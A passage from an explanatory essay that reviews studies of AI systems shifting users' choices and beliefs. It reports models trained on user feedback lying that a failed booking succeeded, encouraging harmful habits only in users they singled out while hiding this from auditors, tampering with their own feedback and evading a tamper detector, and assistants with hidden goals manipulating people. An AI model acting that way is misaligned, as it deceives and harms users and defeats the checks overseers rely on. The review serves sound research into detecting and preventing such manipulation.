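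In one setting, the model tried to book a trip for the user, but the booking tool failed. Users often reacted badly when told about the error, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway. In another setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. The researchers had the simulated users enjoy it if they went ahead, and then give higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. This second setting is the closest to the worry about Ana's app, because the model changed what users chose and then received higher ratings for it. Williams and colleagues accept that this setting is unrealistic.

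They also tested conversations resembling therapy in which only some users gave good feedback when the model encouraged their harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their habits and gave everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect this, and an auditor who looked at a random sample of conversations could easily miss it.

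Two safeguards helped only partly. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour had little effect on the therapy conversations, even when these examples made up three quarters of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the lies, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

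All of these users were simulated, so we can't tell from these results how often real feedback would teach a model to do this. There is some evidence that real people reward agreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of data that Anthropic collected on which responses people preferred. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of people's choices.

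### When the model can't tell who wants flattery

An obvious response is to hide information about users so that the model can't single anyone out. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* by training a model to comfort simulated users, with each user's emotional reaction as the reward. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, but the model could not see which ones. The researchers varied the share of such users from none to half.

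They then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged half of the posters to be at fault. Before training, the model told about 34% of the at-fault posters that they had done nothing wrong. After training, this figure was three to four points higher for every ten percentage points of validation-seekers among the training users. Training with no validation-seekers left it unchanged.

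The model still distinguished people who were at fault from people who weren't about as well as before, but it had become readier to side with everyone. Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. Among at-fault posters, the increase was 11 points for those who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong and 13 points for those who made no request. When the researchers instead told the model each user's goal during training, it singled people out, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, and sided with at least 96% of those who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault.

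So hiding the users' goals changed who got flattered but didn't remove the reward for flattery. If a tenth of the app's users reward it for making them angry, the app may anger only those users if it can identify them, but otherwise it may make everyone's feed a little angrier, including Ana's.

### Teaching people to answer in the expected form

A system can draw the wrong conclusions from honest answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare examples of a system's behaviour, and an algorithm infers a reward function from their choices. The algorithm has to assume how people make these comparisons. It might assume that they prefer the example that collected more total reward, or the one whose decisions were closer to the best available. These standards can disagree. Someone who wins the lottery collects a large reward, even though buying the ticket was a bad decision.

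Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's answers fit the preference model assumed in RLHF, whereas researchers usually look for a better model. Participants learned the scoring rules of a delivery game and then compared pairs of routes. Showing them each route's score under one of two standards moved their answers significantly towards that standard, as did training them to use it. Changing only the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" had a smaller effect, and asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect in this game. These tests of wording had only nine people per group.

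Answers that fitted the assumption usually helped the algorithm learn a better reward function, but training people to add up rewards led to worse results than using untrained people. Training in one game also didn't reliably carry over to another. People kept using the simpler standard in the new game but not the one based on good decisions, perhaps because the second was tiring to calculate.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. They could check the result because they had taught everyone the scoring rules. Nobody has such rules for Ana, so her answers can't be checked the same way. If the app trains her to judge articles by whether she learned a new fact, her answers will become easier to predict, but she may also start to care more about facts and less about good writing. Uesato and colleagues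 feared a similar effect from an assistant that gives people simple preferences. The method seems reasonable if people choose the question openly and fix it before training starts. Letting the system choose would be much riskier, because it would gain by choosing the question whose answers are easiest to satisfy.

### Asking before acting

Uesato and colleagues describe a system that proposes an action, waits for a person to score it, and only then carries it out. Carrying out the action can't affect the score, because the person has already given it. If Ana sets her mix of articles on Sunday evening and the developers score the app by how closely it keeps to that mix, showing her quarrels on Wednesday won't improve that week's score.

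But it could make next Sunday's answer easier to satisfy. To remove that incentive too, the developers have to train the app on each week separately, with no credit for later weeks. Carroll and colleagues find that looking less far ahead helps only partly. The model that lied about bookings was trained on conversations with only two exchanges. A proposal can itself be persuasive, so the wording of Sunday's question matters as well.

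Waiting for a person before every action is slow. Uesato and colleagues therefore propose decoupled approval, in which the system takes one action and asks about another, which it picks independently. It learns only from the answer about the action it asked about. Suppose that when Ana is calm, she rates quarrels 4 out of 10 and local reports 5. Reading a quarrel raises the ratings she gives next by 4 points. The app shows quarrels half the time and local reports half the time. Here are the average ratings it would collect:

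| How the app asks | Quarrels | Local reports |
|---|---|---|
| About what it has just shown her | 8 | 5 |
| About an independent pick, if quarrels raise all her ratings | 6 | 7 |
| About an independent pick, if quarrels raise only her ratings of quarrels | 6 | 5 |

If reading quarrels raises all her ratings equally, asking about an independent pick restores the true gap of one point. The app then has no reason to work her up, because doing so helps both kinds of article equally. But the protection fails if quarrels make her like quarrels more. This is a serious limit because a preference is a ranking. Raising all her ratings equally doesn't change that ranking, so the method protects against inflated ratings but not against changes in her preferences. Uesato and colleagues prove their result only for effects that don't depend on the question, and say that many realistic effects do.

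They tested the method in a game where a system collects apples. The game stored the system's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the system could push. With ordinary training, the system tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes. Training it only on immediate approval, with one common learning method, cut this to 18%. It no longer went looking for the blocks, but still moved them when it came across them. Adding decoupling cut this to 6%, the same as for a system that had learned from feedback it couldn't alter. Penalising the system whenever a detector flagged tampering didn't help, and it tampered in 84% of episodes. It learned to avoid detection by moving the blocks a little at a time, much as the booking model learned to avoid the filter.

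### Someone else asks, or approval earns nothing

The child with disagreeing parents could rig its choice of career because it decided which parent to ask. It couldn't do this if someone else always asked the mother. Similarly, an outside firm could ask Ana a fixed question on fixed dates, without first showing her the app's predictions. The app would then gain nothing from picking a good moment, rewording the question or never asking. It could still gain by changing Ana's preferences between the dates. The firm would also need to be paid by someone with no stake in her answers.

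Developers could also stop rewarding the system for approval. For a system that selects content to get clicks, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) suggests rewarding the clicks that a model predicts from users' original opinions, so the system gains nothing by changing those opinions. Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objectives use the same idea. The predictions must leave out any effect of changed opinions, or the system will again have an incentive to change them.

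A judge who replaces the user can also end up rewarding the user's approval. Zhang and colleagues replaced the users' emotional reactions with ratings by a language model that didn't know what the users wanted and wasn't told to reward agreement. Raising the share of validation-seekers from none to half still made the trained model side with more of the at-fault posters who had asked for honesty. The increase was 13 points, compared with 17 when the users' reactions were the reward. The judge could see in the conversation how pleased the users were, which probably affected its ratings. A judge who sees only the model's replies would be a better test.

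The company can also restore the incentive without changing the training. Suppose it builds ten versions of the app, none of them rewarded for approval, and keeps the one whose users renew most often. If one version happens to make people fond of whatever it shows them, the company will probably keep that one.

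## What have studies of AI systems found when they looked for shifted choices and values?

An AI system can have an incentive to change people without having changed anyone. To look for actual changes, researchers have questioned people before and after they talked with an AI system, compared people who used different systems, and examined records of real conversations. These methods provide different baselines, and not all of them provide one.

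If researchers question Ana before and after a conversation, they use her earlier preference as the baseline. They can see how much her answer changed, but not whether the system changed it, because she might have changed it just as much after thinking about the subject for ten minutes. A randomised control group shows how people change without the treatment, but only on average. A transcript shows what the system wrote and how the person replied, but doesn't separately measure what the person wanted.

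### Four people and a fitness tracker

Suppose four people rate from 1 to 10 how much they want an overpriced fitness tracker, before and after talking with an assistant. Researchers randomly give two of them a neutral assistant and the other two one that secretly promotes the tracker.

| Person | Assistant | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | Neutral | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Omar | Neutral | 4 | 6 | +2 |
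| Ines | Promotes the tracker | 4 | 6 | +2 |
| Tom | Promotes the tracker | 4 | 8 | +4 |

Ratings rose by 1 point on average with the neutral assistant and by 3 with the other, so the promotion seems to have added 2 points. (Four people are far too few to rule out chance, but suppose that thousands showed the same pattern.)

We still can't tell whether the promotion moved Ines. With the neutral assistant, she might have ended at 6 anyway, like Omar, while Tom stayed at 4, like Lena. In that case, the promotion moved Tom by 4 points and Ines by none. Or Ines might have stayed at 4 and Tom might have reached 6, in which case the promotion moved each of them by 2. The average effect is 2 points either way. Comparing Ines's final rating with her earlier one doesn't settle the question, because Omar's rating rose just as much with the neutral assistant.

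### Choices after one conversation

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with 233 people. Some considered three consumer decisions (which fitness tracker, weight-loss medication and clothes shop to choose), and others considered three emotional problems (low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work). For each, the researchers designed one best option and three harmful ones, such as buying a suspiciously cheap product that might not exist, or blaming oneself for everything. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an assistant for at least ten turns and rated them again.

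All the assistants ran on the language model GPT-4o and had the participant's personality scores. The neutral assistant had instructions to help the user. A second had a hidden goal, with 100 points for getting the user to prefer a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. A third had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics.

| What participants did | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
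|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(For harmful switches in purchases, the paper's abstract instead gives 35.8% with the neutral assistant and 62.3% with the hidden goal. That would make the gap about 26 points, not 33.)

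The effects are large, and the list of tactics added almost nothing to these rates. But people also switched to harmful purchases in 28.3% of cases with the neutral assistant, so a harmful switch isn't proof that an assistant caused it. The neutral assistant also gave good advice, so part of the gap may come from the other groups not getting that advice. A group with no assistant would have helped to separate this from the effect of manipulation.

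Few participants seem to have noticed the hidden goal. Among those considering purchases, 87% of people whose assistant had only the hidden goal called it helpful, and 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. When the assistant also had tactics, those figures were 79% and 29%.

However, participants chose for an imaginary user with a stated budget and needs, and had nothing at stake. The experiment shows that an assistant can make people misjudge what would suit someone. It is weaker evidence that an assistant can change what people want for themselves.

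Google DeepMind added financial stakes to its evaluation of its own model, Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The conversations covered public policy, investments and food supplements. Participants could then give up part of a bonus to support a campaign, back their investment strategy or try a supplement. They could also sign a petition or ask to see an adviser. The researchers had invented the campaigns and products, but told participants so only afterwards.

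In one condition, the model had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt. In another, it had the same goal but instructions not to deceive. The control group read cards that also favoured one side, so the experiments measured what a conversation added to a baseline of one-sided reading.

Conversations under both sets of instructions got more people to stake their bonus on an investment strategy than the cards did. In public policy, they made people more willing to sign a petition, but not significantly more willing to donate. In health, they had no significant effect on either kind of action compared with the control group. Results varied between countries, especially between India and the other two.

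Using more manipulative tactics didn't reliably produce more change. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a manipulative tactic when its instructions called for them, compared with 8.8% when they didn't. Yet people's beliefs and actions did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, though these correlations don't establish causation. An auditor who counts tactics in a transcript may therefore learn how the model behaved but not how much it changed people's beliefs or actions.

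A system without a hidden goal can also affect choices. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than the original. The summaries tended to sound more positive than the reviews.

### Beliefs, and how long they stay changed

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. Some of the assistants had a hidden incentive, which was either harmful, such as steering people towards paid products, or prosocial, such as pointing out cheaper ones. Some assistants also had a profile of the user. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for example that paid mental health tools generally work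 better than free practices.

Ratings rose by 3.3 points on average across the whole sample, but few people's ratings changed by about that much. The median change was near zero and the standard deviation was about 22 points, so many people's ratings changed little while others changed a lot.

The researchers then gave four language models each conversation, the statement and the person's first rating, and had them predict the second rating. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. The best model, GPT-4o, accounted for only about a fifth of the variation and was wrong by 14 points on average. Adding people's demographics and personality scores didn't consistently improve the predictions. According to the abstract, models underestimate how much people change, but the detailed results are mixed. Without the personal information, GPT-4o predicted an average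 change of 2.0 points, while Gemini 2.0 Flash predicted 5.5 and Llama 3.1 predicted 6.1.

Existing tests for manipulative language did much worse. Of the scores that Shen and colleagues tried, only a rating of overall persuasiveness correlated significantly with how much people changed, at 0.14. This is consistent with the bicycle shop example, where the manipulative pitch failed and the honest advice worked.

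A predictor can get the change right without detecting the assistant's influence. A perfect predictor would also have predicted Omar's 2-point rise with the neutral assistant. Some of the correlation may come from the first rating alone, since someone who starts at 95 has little room to go up.

Some changes in belief last for weeks. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed a political issue with a model instructed to persuade them. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the average immediate effect on their opinions remained.

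In most such experiments, people are paid to discuss a subject that the researchers choose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They recruited 3,160 registered American voters to use a chatbot they had built, which behaved normally for the first four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's earlier view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others kept the normal chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

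| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The chatbot had few opportunities for hidden persuasion. Basic income never came up in conversation for four in ten people, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. When it did come up, the chatbot's remarks on it ran to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But the lack of opportunities doesn't fully explain the result, because people whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard the arguments more than twice as often as those with the fewest, and their views changed no more.

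Compared with users of the normal chatbot, users of the persuasive one rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less inclined to keep using it. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people but might also lose more users.

The 0.36 may somewhat overstate the real change. People answered straight after a conversation whose purpose was obvious, and some may have wanted to please the researchers, as in the experiments with hints by de Quidt and colleagues. A wish to please is less likely to explain effects that last for weeks. In a side test by Velez and colleagues, a paid conversation with a chatbot that presented social media favourably moved people's attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later.

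The average effect of hidden persuasion was small, at 0.05 points on a five-point scale, but it could have been large for some people. One person in twenty may have moved by a full point while nobody else moved, or many people may have moved towards the chatbot's side and almost as many away from it. We can't distinguish these cases by comparing the results with the control group.

A shift in belief may also be an improvement. A review of nine trials, cited by Velez and colleagues, found that conversations with AI systems reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. Shen and colleagues describe DeliberationBench, an experiment with 4,088 Americans in which language models moved opinions in broadly the same direction as deliberative polls had, though the comparison was between groups, not individuals.

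### A million and a half conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary use of Anthropic's assistant Claude, where no researcher had told the model to persuade anyone. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic and the University of Toronto, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025.

One study defines a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are "inauthentic to their values", or their actions don't fit their values. Values here are deep principles that guide someone across many situations, not passing wants. In the study's example, someone has to decide whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. She knows that the forest matters ecologically, but an assistant pressures her, without her noticing, into thinking that economic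 needs should come first. Her value judgement is then inauthentic even though her beliefs are accurate. The same would be true if the assistant pressured her, against her own values, towards protecting the forest.

Applying this definition requires knowing the user's values, which a transcript usually doesn't reveal. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For value judgements, they rated how far people handed moral questions to the assistant. Occasionally asking for its opinion counted as mild, regularly asking whether one is a good person as moderate, and trusting only the assistant's ethical guidance as severe. A conversation could be rated severe even if the user would have reached the same verdict alone.

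| What might be distorted | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None detected |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

The last column also counts conversations with moderate potential, so it isn't a share of the severe ones. In this sample, 0.018% is about 270 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

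In the relationship conversations, people asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. The assistant sometimes called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave. Among conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgements, nearly all the users had asked for such verdicts, and few pushed back. That is worrying, but people also ask friends for verdicts, and some of these partners may have been manipulative.

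In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people's short-term preferences may conflict with their long-term interests, though they accept that people may want to defer. Approval was below average when there were signs that someone's actions or value judgements had actually gone against their values. But it was above average when people seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they still held them, so approval fails as a test where the influence has been most effective.

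Some users sent a partner, relative or someone they were dating a message that the assistant had drafted, and regretted it. They later told the assistant things like "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. (These phrases come from machine-written summaries and are not exact quotations.) Their regret is the nearest thing to an individual baseline in this research, because the users themselves compared what they had done with what they would otherwise have done.

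However, regret is an imperfect baseline because it may depend on how the recipient responded. Many of the messages led to rejection, arguments or blocking. If Ana sends her sister an apology written by a chatbot and her sister replies angrily, Ana may say that the apology didn't sound like her. If her sister had replied warmly, Ana might have felt that the same apology expressed what she meant.

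The researchers could also detect regret only if someone returned to the same conversation and expressed it. They consider their figures for actual disempowerment a likely lower bound, so finding no distorted value judgements in the main sample is weak evidence that there were none. The classifier's errors could make the figures too high or too low. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels.

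The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential grew between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the cause was new models, changes in how people used them, or changes in who left ratings.

### Preferences that last

Very little of this evidence concerns lasting preferences. Sabour, Akbulut and their colleagues measured choices immediately after a conversation. The month-long follow-up and the eight weeks of hidden persuasion both concerned opinions on political issues. Someone who changes her mind about basic income may care as much as before about security or fairness, and may only have learned something about what the policy would do.

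*Tailored to you* (2026) comes somewhat closer, because it is about people's habits of using AI. In the experiment, 992 people asked a language model for advice every day for five days. Some used a model that remembered their earlier conversations or had their answers to a survey. They sought advice and shared information differently from people whose model had neither. That could be the start of a lasting preference for asking an AI system first, but five days is too short to tell. The control group also used a language model, so the comparison would miss any change that both kinds of model caused.

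None of these studies measured people's deeper values before they used an AI system and again months later, with a control group. Nor did any estimate what each person would have wanted without the system. Several recorded each person's earlier answer as a baseline, but estimated the system's effect from group averages.

Repeated measurements would bring researchers closer to an individual baseline. Suppose Ana rates her interest in politics every week for ten weeks before she gets an AI assistant, and her answers vary between 4 and 6. If she then answers 9 every week for six months, her usual ups and downs probably don't explain the change. An election might, so the researchers would also need to compare her with people who gave similar earlier ratings and lived through the same months without the assistant. If those people rose to 7 on average, the best guess would be that the assistant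 accounts for 2 points of Ana's increase. But Ana might have risen to 9 without the assistant, as some of those people would have.
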